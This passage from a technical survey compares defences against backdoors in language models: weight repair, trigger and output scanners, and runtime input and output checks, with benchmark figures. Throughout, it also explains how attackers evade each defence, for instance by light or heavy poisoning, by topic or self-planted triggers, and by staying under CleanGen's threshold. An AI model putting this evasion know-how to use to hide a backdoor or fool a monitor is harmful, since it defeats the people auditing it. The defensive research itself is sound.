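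W2SDefense uses a small model to repair a large one. The defender trains the small model on clean data, then fine-tunes the large suspect model to imitate the small one's internal representations. The small model doesn't have to be as capable as the large one, because it serves as an example of how a model without the backdoor processes the inputs.

In Fan and colleagues' comparison, W2SDefense had the lowest average attack success of the ten defences, at 10.0%, and 10.5% on the 30-billion-parameter model. But it used 10,000 clean examples for each combination of model, attack and task, compared with 100 for CROW, and clean performance on one of the tasks fell by 6.7 points. A defender with that much clean data and a trusted base model might do better to discard the suspect model and fine-tune the base model again.

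### The same repair can get very different scores

Four of the studies above tested CROW on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with backdoors that concern harmful requests. Their results, averaged over each study's attacks, differ widely. The row for Zeng, Niu and colleagues covers only dirty-label attacks and uses their Llama-specific undefended rates.

| Tested by | No defence | With CROW |
|---|---|---|
| Huo and colleagues | 73.7% | 71.7% |
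| *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* | 84.9% | 81.1% |
| Li, Han and colleagues | 81.1% | 56.9% |
| Zeng, Niu and colleagues | 72.0% | 13.9% |

Fan and colleagues also got good results from CROW, with attack success averaging 11.8% across their three models. All four rows in the table use the same model, so model size can't explain the differences between them.

Differences in scoring may explain part of the gap. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, while Li, Han and colleagues count an answer only if one classifier labels it unsafe and another labels it as following the request. The studies also use different attacks and different clean data for the repair. All four propose a rival to CROW, so they may not have tuned CROW carefully. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* mostly keeps the default settings of BackdoorLLM, where CROW had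 already failed against jailbreaks.

Scores for BEEAR also vary, and attack success alone can be misleading. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, BEEAR reduced the success of a random-string trigger from 83.8% to 8.1%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10, so BEEAR had mostly stopped the backdoor by ruining the model. Zeng, Niu and colleagues report only attack success for BEEAR, so this kind of damage wouldn't appear in their figures.

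## Can a defender tell whether a finished model has a backdoor?

A defender can often detect a backdoor that makes a model produce one fixed output, such as a particular label or sentence. Detectors built for small classifiers rely on the classifier having only a few possible labels, and adapted versions did only slightly better than guessing on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two newer scanners find most fixed-output backdoors in large models, but backdoors that produce varied answers or are triggered by a topic are still hard to find.

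Detection doesn't require a repair. A defender who finds a backdoor in a downloaded model can simply use a different one.

### Searching for a classifier's trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a suspect model's trigger by searching for an input that makes the model misbehave. It was first used on image classifiers. For each label, the defender calculates the smallest change to a picture that makes the model choose that label. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, the model probably has a backdoor.

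This doesn't work directly on text, because a word can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel can. Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues (2021), in *T-Miner*, got around the problem by training a second network to add words to nonsense sentences so that the suspect classifier switches from one label to another. T-Miner keeps the additions that switch the label of most sentences. Some additions can do this to clean classifiers too, so T-Miner flags a classifier only if at least one of the additions it kept is an outlier in the classifier's internal representations.

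T-Miner correctly detected whether a classifier had a backdoor about 98.75% of the time, across 1,100 classifiers that covered five tasks and three kinds of network. It needs no clean data, but it assumes that the trigger is a short phrase, typically of one to four words.

Two methods from 2022, PICCOLO and DBS, search for the trigger more directly by treating words as continuous vectors. A language model already represents each word or token as a vector. During the search, each position in the possible trigger holds a mixture of all of them:

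$$e_i = \sum_{v \in V} w_{i,v}\, E_v, \qquad w_i = \text{softmax}(z_i / T)$$

Here $E_v$ is the vector for the item $v$ in the vocabulary $V$, and the weights $w_{i,v}$ add up to 1 at each position $i$. Because the weights can change gradually, the defender can use gradient descent on the numbers $z_i$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{CE}(M(x \oplus t),\, y_{\text{target}})\big]$$

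In this formula, $x$ is a clean text with a label other than the target, and $x \oplus t$ is the same text with the possible trigger $t$ attached. The cross-entropy, CE, is low when the model $M$ gives a high probability to the target label. An attacker couldn't type a mixture of words, so DBS adjusts the temperature $T$ during the search to push the weights towards a single token at each position. PICCOLO searches for whole words instead, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the ones it finds.

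The defender repeats the search for each label. If a short input switches nearly all the examples to one label, the model is suspicious.

Liu, Shen and colleagues observe in *PICCOLO* that earlier techniques worked well for single-character or single-word triggers but less well for complex ones. All of these searches look for particular words, but a trigger such as a sentence structure or writing style has none to reconstruct. A search may still happen to find words with a similar effect.

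### Learning to recognise poisoned weights

A defender can also train a classifier to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones using statistics of their weights. This requires a collection of both kinds of model for training.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) used a version of a backdoor detector that had won a competition. It records the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of the weights in each layer. They trained 100 models, half of them poisoned, to build and tune the detector. They then compared it with PICCOLO and DBS on 140 sentiment classifiers, half of them with backdoors, from TrojAI, a research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA.

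| Detector | Clean models judged correctly | Backdoored models judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Weight statistics | 100% | 69% |

A defender can calculate weight statistics quickly, without assuming what the trigger looks like. But the detector needs example models that resemble the suspect model, and larger models take more storage and computation. At 2 bytes per weight, 100 complete copies of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 1.4 terabytes, and the defender has to train them all. TrojAI found that the signal also gets weaker as models grow.

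### Backdoors trained more lightly or more heavily

Benchmarks usually contain backdoors planted with ordinary training settings. For example, the TrojAI competition described by Yan and colleagues used poisoning rates of 1% to 10%. An attacker who controls training can choose other settings to avoid detection.

Yan and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-base, with one dataset of film reviews and one of hate speech. They planted backdoors in three ways:

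| Training | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | At 70% attack success |
| Light | 0.5% | 0.000005 | At 70% attack success |
| Heavy | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes |

The experiments covered 18 combinations of three triggers (a rare word, a sentence and a sentence structure), the same three detectors and the two datasets. Light and heavy training each made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of the 18. On hate speech, the detector based on weight statistics went from catching every backdoored model to catching none. PICCOLO caught almost none of the backdoors in film-review classifiers even with moderate training, despite its good score on the TrojAI models.

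Light and heavy training both defeat a trigger search, but for different reasons. After light training, the model gives the attacker's label less confidently, so the search may reach the real trigger without flagging it. After heavy training, only the exact trigger works. Nearby mixtures of words have almost no effect, so the gradient does little to guide the search. Heavy training also moves the weights much further than in the models used to train the weight-based detector.

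An attacker who only supplies data can't choose the learning rate or the number of training passes, but can easily poison only a small share of the data. In the usual version of the film-review dataset, 0.5% is about 35 sentences, roughly the number that Souly and colleagues' formula gives for a fairly reliable backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model.

These experiments show that a good benchmark score was weak evidence of security even at BERT's size. They used only one small model, so they don't establish whether large models have the same weakness.

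### How the search grows

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens. If a trigger has three tokens, the number of candidates is

$$30{,}522^3 \approx 2.8 \times 10^{13}$$

The defender has to try these against only a handful of labels. For a text generator, the attacker's output is unknown too. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the number of possible ten-token outputs alone is

$$128{,}256^{10} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{51}$$

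If a defender could test a million candidates per second, the first search would take about 11 months and the second about $4 \times 10^{37}$ years. The second figure doesn't include any triggers.

Gradients make the first search practical. One gradient calculation estimates how every token in the vocabulary would affect the loss at every position, so the defender can improve a candidate over perhaps a thousand steps instead of trying trillions of candidates. But the calculation needs a target, so the defender has to repeat the search for each possible one, which is feasible with two labels but not with $10^{51}$ possible outputs.

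In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried to search for the trigger and the output together. Their method looks for a trigger that makes the model respond in the same way to different prompts, and builds the output one token at a time. Each new token adds a requirement, because the trigger must still produce all the earlier ones.

Four search methods failed to converge on a Llama-2-7B model with a known backdoor. Their loss was still about 4.5 after 1,000 steps, while the real trigger and output had a loss of 0.1. Shen and colleagues then tested five methods on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the methods averaged an ROC-AUC of 0.61. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect detector would get 1.

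DBS, one of the five, averaged 0.64. This is the most direct test here of whether a detector from the BERT era transfers, and it mostly didn't. Shen and colleagues were proposing a rival method and had to adapt DBS themselves, so someone else might get better results from it, but the missing target would still be a problem.

Large models used as classifiers don't have this problem, and *CSO-LLM* has had more success on them. It combines a search over continuous vectors with one that adds tokens one by one, and reports strong detection and accurate trigger reconstruction on several classification tasks and several kinds of large language model. This suggests that open-ended output is a bigger obstacle than the number of parameters.

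Even then, the defender has to ignore words that legitimately affect the label. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally makes a "positive" label more likely for a review. Its method excludes such words from the search, using a small set of clean prompts for each possible response.

### Searching for the output instead

After these failures, Shen and colleagues proposed BAIT, which searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A poisoned model has learned this output as a sequence that appears in hardly any training text besides the poisoned examples. If the defender adds the sequence's first token after an ordinary prompt, the model therefore tends to continue with the rest, even without the trigger.

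BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an output. It adds each one to 20 clean prompts and lets the model continue, choosing tokens that are likely across all the prompts. For an output of $m$ tokens, the score is

$$Q = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[P(a_t \mid x,\, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})\big]$$

The score is the average probability of each token $a_t$ given the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it. After most starting tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt, so the score is low. BAIT flags a model if any sequence scores above 0.9.

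Always picking the most likely token can fail because 20 prompts give only a rough estimate of each token's probability. In one poisoned model, the estimate was 0.17 for the correct second token and 0.26 for a wrong one. With 300 or more prompts, the estimate for the correct token settled at 0.68. So when several tokens look plausible, BAIT checks the five most likely and picks the one with the most predictable continuation.

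For Llama 2, this reduces a search over $32{,}000^7$ possible seven-token outputs to 32,000 starting points. BAIT averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on the models where the older methods averaged 0.61. In a test of 20 larger models, including 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, it separated the clean and backdoored ones perfectly. It needs only next-token probabilities, not the weights, and it correctly flagged three poisoned models that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service.

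Scanning time depends a lot on the size of the model's vocabulary. Scanning Llama-2-7B took about five minutes, while scanning Gemma-7B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, took 40.

Shen and colleagues also tried to evade BAIT, their own detector. They put fragments of the attacker's output into clean training answers to break the link between one token and the next. This worked once 20% of the examples were poisoned and another 20% contained fragments, but the model's normal performance fell by about a third. They also evaded BAIT by poisoning 10% of the examples and using 20 differently worded versions of the output, but the attack then worked only about half the time.

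BAIT relies on the trigger always producing nearly the same text. *bi-GRPO* (2025) describes a Llama-2-7B-Chat model with a jailbreak backdoor that BAIT classified as clean, probably because the model gives a different harmful answer to each request. BAIT also missed the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which are triggered by the length of the input, although it raised no false alarms on the clean versions of those models.

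### A competition to find jailbreak triggers

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams tried to find the triggers of five jailbreak backdoors. The organisers had planted these in Llama-2-7B models by poisoning 25% of the human feedback. The teams knew that every model had a backdoor and what it did. They also had a reward model that scored how safe an answer was, so they didn't have to search for an unknown output.

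Triggers could have up to 15 tokens, which allowed about $4 \times 10^{67}$ possibilities. Each team submitted one string per model, which the organisers added to 2,300 test questions. They then summed the five models' average safety scores, with lower totals indicating more harmful answers.

| Entry | Total score | Share of the real triggers' effect |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 12.0 | 0% |
| Third place | −20.4 | 65% |
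| Second place | −29.7 | 84% |
| First place | −33.4 | 91% |
| Real triggers | −37.7 | 100% |

The runner-up found one trigger exactly and all but the last character of another. But five of the 12 entries achieved less than a quarter of the real triggers' effect.

The top two teams had help that a real defender would lack. All five models came from the same base model and differed mainly in their triggers, so the teams compared each token's vector across the five. The vectors for tokens in a model's trigger had usually changed more than those for other tokens. For four of the models, this let the winning team cut the 32,001 tokens in the vocabulary to between 33 and 62 candidates. The third-placed team, which didn't compare the models this way, used gradients and random changes to look for strings that made harmful answers more likely, and it did much worse.

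As with DeCNIP's search, finding a string that works doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. For one model, the winning team found a string that worked better than the real trigger and had no tokens in common with it. The competition tested how well people could reconstruct triggers. It had no clean models, so it couldn't test whether people could tell which models had backdoors.

### What TrojAI learned

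TrojAI ran from 2020 and held repeated competitions in which research teams tried to detect backdoors in models they hadn't seen. It covered images, text and reinforcement learning, and moved on to large language models after Meta released LLaMA in 2023.

In the final report, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models got larger. Trigger inversion takes much more computation than analysing a model's weights. They also found that a detector for one kind of AI often failed on another, and that moving to a new domain took the teams a lot of work.

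BAIT got a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00 in the programme's nineteenth round, which used Llama-2-7B models. The triggers and outputs in that round were random sentences of 5 to 20 words, and BAIT is designed to find fixed sentences. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved "security crisis" and call traditional detection methods obsolete for them. They are concerned about subtler triggers, such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, and about the huge number of possible inputs.

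The programme also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model develops without an attacker. For example, an image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, and someone could exploit that association much like a planted trigger. Detecting such a weakness doesn't show that anyone sabotaged the model, but the defender may still want to fix it.

### Using the model's memory of its poison

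Language models memorise some of their training data, including poisoned examples. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) use this to build a four-step scanner that doesn't have to search the whole vocabulary.

1. Give the model only the markers that come before a user's message in its chat format, and let it continue. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Many of the resulting texts resemble training examples, sometimes complete with the trigger.
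2. Group similar texts and extract the strings that keep recurring.
3. Score short pieces of these strings by how the model reacts to them, and keep the best ten.
4. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a trigger.

The score in the third step uses three signs of an active backdoor. For a candidate string $x$, averaged over ordinary prompts $p$, it is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}\big]$$

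The first term is low when attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate is low, because poisoned models tend to process a trigger separately from the rest of the input. The second is low when the model's output probabilities are unusually concentrated. The third is low when the model becomes unlikely to give its normal answer. The parameters $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the terms' weights.

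Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The two backdoors were modelled on those in *Sleeper Agents*. One makes the model output a fixed hostile phrase, and the other makes it write insecure code. The scanner found working triggers in 36 of the 41 fixed-phrase models and 5 of the 6 insecure-code models. It didn't flag any of 13 clean models.

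The table compares detection rates for the fixed phrase. ICLScan, the third method, tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. To use it, the defender has to know what the attacker's backdoor does.

| Model | Parameters | Backdoored models | *The Trigger in the Haystack* | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
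| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Some of BAIT's reported rates don't fit the stated numbers of models. The rate for Llama-3.1 is 77%, but 9 out of 12 would be 75% and 10 out of 12 would be 83%. The rates would fit if each group had one more model, perhaps a clean one. Small differences in the table therefore mean little. The new scanner shows no sign of getting worse as models get larger. It also found the triggers in all three versions of a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model.

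In three of the five misses with the fixed phrase, the scanner picked part of the attacker's output instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the recurring strings. The scanner doesn't always need to find the exact trigger, because part of it often works. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

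### How far the scanner's results apply

The test made the poison unusually easy to recover. Half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples for the fixed phrase were poisoned, all with the same trigger and output. For Phi-4-mini, 54% of the texts from the first step contained the trigger, but a model that only imitated its fine-tuning data would produce it about half the time. With 100 poisoned examples among 100,000, such a model would produce the trigger about once in 1,000 texts, and the scanner generates only 510. A model that had strongly memorised the poisoned examples could produce the trigger more often, but the experiments didn't test poisoning rates that low.

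The scanner also assumes that the model learned the backdoor in fine-tuning. Web pages don't contain chat markers, so these markers may not make the model reproduce poisoned text from pretraining, particularly after clean post-training has taught it what normally follows them.

The scanner can find a trigger without knowing the attacker's goal, but its final check requires some idea of that goal. To detect the fixed phrase, it measured whether answers to 24 different questions became alike. To detect insecure code, it used a program that looks for security flaws. A defender worried about slanted political answers would first have to devise another measure.

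It is encouraging that there were no false alarms, but 13 models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. Even if the true rate were 20%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. The reported results for clean models also cover only the check for similar answers, not the one for insecure code.

False alarms matter a lot when someone scans a public collection of models. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models have a fixed-phrase backdoor. A scanner that catches 88% of them and has a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 9 backdoored models and about 500 clean ones.

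Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model they can only reach through an online service. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that developers insert as a hidden fingerprint to identify their model. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

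### Triggers with no fixed wording

A trigger can be a topic or a situation, with no recurring string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether memorisation would reveal a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a series of novels. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. This tested only the scanner's premise, not the whole scanner. Even if more such texts had appeared, they might not have shared a phrase for the scanner's second step to extract.

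Knowing what the backdoor does helps only a little. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the unwanted action and tried to work out which situation triggers it. They searched for changes to the model's activations that produce the action, then used sparse autoencoder features to interpret those changes. This method recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

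*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger. The model could describe a trigger that is a topic or a situation as well as one that is a string. The defender could then check the description by writing a few prompts that fit it and seeing whether the model misbehaves.

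## Can a backdoor be caught while the model is in use?

Checks on a running model catch some backdoors, mainly those that have an out-of-place trigger or always produce the same output. Classic checks look for a trigger in the input and tend to miss triggers that read naturally, in BERT as well as in large models. Newer checks examine the output and work better on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but they need a second model or assume that the attacker's output never varies. Developers can also restrict an agent's actions, which helps even if no check detects the backdoor.

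### Deleting out-of-place words

ONION cleans each text before the suspect model reads it. A rare trigger word makes a sentence less fluent, which raises its perplexity. GPT-2 calculates the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole text, and then the perplexity $p_i$ with word $i$ removed. The word's suspicion score is

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

ONION deletes every word whose score is above a threshold. Suppose an attacker has inserted the made-up word "vorn" into a short review, and the whole sentence has a perplexity of 310 (all numbers in this example are invented):

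| Word removed | Perplexity without it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The | 335 | −25 |
| acting | 285 | 25 |
| was | 390 | −80 |
| vorn | 70 | 240 |
| really | 300 | 10 |
| good | 340 | −30 |

With a threshold of 50, ONION deletes only "vorn". At 20, it also deletes "acting", which would probably do no harm here because "good" still shows that the review is positive. Qi and colleagues used clean examples to set the threshold as low as they could without hurting accuracy.

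ONION made backdoor attacks on BERT succeed less often, but many still worked. On SST-2, a rare-word backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 38%. ONION deleted the trigger from 690 of the 912 test sentences, and the attack then succeeded 18% of the time. In the other 222, the trigger remained and the attack always succeeded. When the trigger was a whole inserted sentence, the success rate fell to 37% on AG News but only to 76% on SST-2. Averaged over all the tests, accuracy on clean inputs dropped by about one point.

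### Testing how firmly a prediction holds

STRIP and RAP instead alter the text and look for predictions that hardly change, since a trigger that remains in the text usually overrides everything else. When Yang and colleagues inserted a trigger into a text of 200 random words, BERT still gave the attacker's label more than 99% of the time.

STRIP makes several copies of an input, replaces some of the words in each copy, and runs the model on all of them. The predictions for a clean input should vary as its words change, so STRIP flags an input if its predictions barely vary.

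RAP needs only one altered copy. The defender chooses a label to protect, such as "not spam", and a rare word to use as a test word. The defender then adjusts the test word's embedding until adding the word to clean texts lowers the model's confidence in that label by a moderate amount, such as 0.1. For each new input $x$ that the model gives the protected label $y$, RAP calculates

$$\delta(x) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x + r)$$

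where $r$ is the test word. If confidence in a genuine positive review falls from 0.97 to 0.80, $\delta$ is 0.17 and the review passes. If confidence in a triggered negative review falls only from 0.99 to 0.98, $\delta$ is 0.01 and RAP flags it.

Yang and colleagues compared the three checks on BERT-base, using three sentiment datasets and two toxicity datasets. They set each check's threshold so that it rejected about 1% of clean inputs. The table shows the share of poisoned inputs that each check let through, averaged over the five datasets, with the range in brackets.

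| Check | Rare-word trigger | Sentence trigger | Calculations per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 25% (4–73%) | 35% (1–83%) | One per copy, plus one |
| ONION | 19% (3–52%) | 98% (94–100%) | One, plus one perplexity per word and one for the whole text |
| RAP | Under 0.1% (0–0.2%) | 0.3% (0–1.4%) | Two |

STRIP did worse than in its original tests, probably because the attacker inserted the trigger only once. When STRIP replaced words to make altered copies of a text, it sometimes replaced the trigger, and that copy then behaved like a clean text. ONION did badly on toxicity partly because swear words, like triggers, are rare, so it deleted the words that made a text offensive.

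ONION looks much worse against sentence triggers here than in the tests by Qi and colleagues. One likely reason is that the stricter limit on rejecting clean inputs forces a higher threshold. The trigger sentences also differed.

RAP's scores are excellent, but they come from the paper that proposed it, which tested it against attackers who didn't know about the defence. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to make its predictions on clean texts more stable too, which would narrow the gap that RAP measures. RAP also requires access to the model's embeddings and a label to protect. A chat model has no such label unless the defender defines one, such as "complies with the request".

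### Translating the trigger away

Back-translation translates every input into another language and back, so the defender doesn't have to identify the trigger. A rare word may disappear in translation, and an unusual sentence structure may turn into a more common one.

Back-translation works only if the trigger is in the wording. A good translation preserves the topic of a request, so it also preserves a trigger that is a topic. In the Verilog experiments described earlier, paraphrasing by GPT-5 left attack success above 50% because the model responded to words related to the trigger. Back-translation can also damage inputs in which exact wording matters, such as code, names and quotations.

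### ONION on large models

ONION has trouble with text generators, but it already had much of the same trouble with classifiers. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) tested it on models that turn one text into another, such as translation systems. ONION missed far more triggers than it found, because the attack kept the sentence structure intact.

*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports a similar pattern in large language models used for classification. After ONION cleaned AG News articles, an attack that spreads several trigger words over the prompt still succeeded 26% to 50% of the time, depending on the model. This backdoor needs all its trigger words, so ONION only has to delete one to stop it. Two other attacks still succeeded at least 98% of the time.

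Wang and colleagues, who proposed ConfGuard, tested ONION on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ordinary triggers in the user's input. When the trigger was a writing style or sentence structure and the attacker's output was a command, cleaning the input with ONION stopped the model from producing that output in 1% to 20% of attacks. These rates are poor, but ONION had also failed against a sentence-structure trigger on BERT.

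The results for rare words are more surprising, because ONION should handle these well. The table shows the share of attacks caught, by dataset and by the output the attacker wanted.

| Dataset | Link to a website | Web page code | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA (multiple choice) | 21% | 66% | 4% |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 58% | 9% | 3% |
| UltraChat (chat) | 55% | 58% | 54% |

ONION doesn't use the model's output, and the rare words came from the same short list each time, so it should have deleted them about equally often in each row. But on the multiple-choice datasets, the rates vary enormously with the output. Some of the poisoned models may have kept producing the attacker's output after ONION deleted the trigger. The 3% and 4% are therefore weak evidence that ONION can't find rare words in prompts for a large model.

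Long prompts are a clearer problem, because perplexity is based on an average over all the tokens, so one odd word affects it less in a longer text. Suppose an odd word adds 10 to the total negative log-probability. This multiplies perplexity by $e^{10/10} \approx 2.7$ in a sentence of 10 tokens, but by only $e^{10/500} \approx 1.02$ in a prompt of 500 tokens. If the rest of the prompt has a perplexity of 20, deleting the word lowers perplexity by about 0.4, well below the threshold of 5 that Wang and colleagues used.

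A defender could use ONION to check the prompt one sentence at a time, but would still need a calculation for every word. Either way, the difficulty comes from the length of the input rather than the size of the protected model.

STRIP also did badly on Llama-2-7B in the comparison described earlier, though size may not be the reason.

### Triggers in the model's own earlier answers

*The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) described a jailbreak backdoor that needs no trigger in the user's messages. The attacker first asks a harmless question likely to make the model use a certain uncommon word. Once that word is in the conversation, the model complies with a harmful request in the next turn.

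The study planted the backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Gemma-7B-it and DeepSeek-R1 by poisoning 5%, 10% or 20% of 1,000 fine-tuning examples. It then tried three input checks and quantizing the model's weights. The table shows attack success averaged over the three poisoning rates, counting only conversations in which the model had used the trigger word.

| Model | No defence | ONION | Back-translation | RAP | Quantization |
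|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 96% | 91% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 100% | 100% | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 88% | 78% | 90% | 78% |

None of the defences had much effect. The small differences mean little, because the reported rates suggest about 100 conversations per test, and the model used the trigger word in only 10 to 68 of them.

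This experiment is weak evidence about whether input checks transfer to large models. ONION and back-translation clean the user's input, which here contained no trigger to remove. BERT classifiers don't write answers, so they can't serve as a comparison. The experiment shows that checking only the user's messages leaves part of the conversation unchecked, which would be true for a chat model of any size.

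A defence could check the whole conversation, including the model's earlier answers. ONION might still miss the trigger, because it is a real word that makes sense in its sentence. Back-translation is more likely to replace the word, but it would have to rewrite the model's answers before the model reads them again.

Quantization, by contrast, changes the model itself, so the location of the trigger shouldn't matter. Its failure here agrees with the BackdoorLLM results, in which it barely affected any backdoor.

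### Comparing each token with a second model

CleanGen checks what the model writes, so it doesn't matter where the trigger is. It assumes that a backdoored model gives the attacker's preferred tokens a much higher probability than another model would. For each token $x_t$, it calculates

$$s_t = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}{P_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}$$

where $P$ comes from the suspect model and $P_{\text{ref}}$ from the reference model. If $s_t$ is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and uses the reference model's choice instead. The suspect model then continues from there.

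To save time, the suspect model writes four tokens, and the reference model then checks all four in one pass. If the second token is suspicious, CleanGen replaces it and throws away the third and fourth, which the suspect model must write again. On ordinary requests, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested CleanGen against five published backdoors in 7-billion-parameter models. The backdoors' goals included slanted opinions, inserted code, promotion of a brand and harmful answers. CleanGen cut attack success from between 20% and 77% to at most 3%, and hardly changed helpfulness scores. In BackdoorLLM, CleanGen stopped forced refusals, but jailbreak backdoors still worked 42% of the time. One possible reason is that once an answer has begun to comply, CleanGen's reference model also assigns a fairly high probability to a harmful continuation.

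CleanGen needs a reference model that uses the same tokenizer. Li, Xu and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning a base model on 2,000 public examples. They found that CleanGen still worked with a backdoored reference model. But the reference must not have the same backdoor as the model being defended. If both models learned the backdoor from the same web text, they may give the attacker's tokens similar probabilities, and the ratio between them will stay close to 1.

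The threshold also leaves room for subtle attacks. A probability can't exceed 1, so CleanGen can only replace a token if the reference model gives it a probability of at most 5%. If the reference model gives a critical adjective a 2% chance, an attacker can raise its chance in the backdoored model to 39% and CleanGen will still accept it. An attacker who knew about CleanGen could aim for answers that lean in one direction but contain no very unlikely words.

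Estimates of CleanGen's delay vary. Li, Xu and colleagues measured an average increase of 30% in the time per token. Wang and colleagues found that answers took 2.4 times as long, and in the OBBR study the whole job took about seven times as long.

### Slanted answers

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) tested CleanGen and CROW against backdoors that slant a model's opinions. The attacker builds the model and can poison anywhere from 5% to 100% of the fine-tuning data. The tests used Llama-2-7B-Chat and covered abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. GPT-5-nano scored how negative each answer was, from 0 to 1.

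Attempts to make the model more positive mostly failed, perhaps because it was already quite positive. The most effective negative backdoor used the topic itself as the trigger. In one version, the model gave a slanted answer, and in the other, the poisoned examples combined a normal answer with the slanted text. The table shows average scores for both versions, compared with 0.13 for an unpoisoned model.

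| Poisoned answers | No defence | CROW | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted text only | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Normal answer plus slanted text | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.13 |

CleanGen brought the answers back to about the original level of negativity, while CROW had little effect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model's accuracy stayed at 46% with CleanGen but fell to 40% and 33% with CROW.

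This result is encouraging, because the attacker's output had no fixed wording and the trigger was not a particular word. But the reference model was the original, unpoisoned Llama-2-7B-Chat, so CleanGen is worth using only if the suspect model has a useful skill that the original lacks. MMLU scores don't show whether CleanGen would preserve such a skill. Das and colleagues note that the defender has to keep two models in memory. Their attacker also didn't try to stay below CleanGen's threshold.

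### Looking for runs of certainty

ConfGuard looks for a long run of tokens that the model gives a probability close to 1, and it doesn't need a second model. In the main tests, it raised an alarm when more than 10 tokens in a row each had a probability above 0.99.

The idea comes from how often the model sees the attacker's output during training. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 examples with the same output and training makes three passes through the data, the model sees that output 3,000 times but each clean answer only three times. The model therefore memorises the attacker's output and gives each word a very high probability when writing it. Normal writing usually has points where several next words are reasonable, and these break up any run of high-probability words.

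Wang and colleagues compared ConfGuard with three other checks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The detection figures are averages over five triggers and three datasets, with a command as the attacker's output. The times are for one trigger and one dataset. The perplexity filter rejects inputs with unusually high perplexity.

| Check | Attacks caught | False alarms | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.42 seconds |
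| Perplexity filter | 78% | 44% | 7.33 seconds |
| ONION | 10% | 6% | 10.94 seconds |
| CleanGen, used as a detector | 82% | 24% | 13.12 seconds |
| ConfGuard | 99% | 5% | 5.44 seconds |

The comparison is a little unfair to CleanGen, which normally replaces tokens instead of raising alarms. Wang and colleagues counted an alarm if CleanGen's answer differed enough in meaning from the original, so a harmless change of wording could count as a false alarm.

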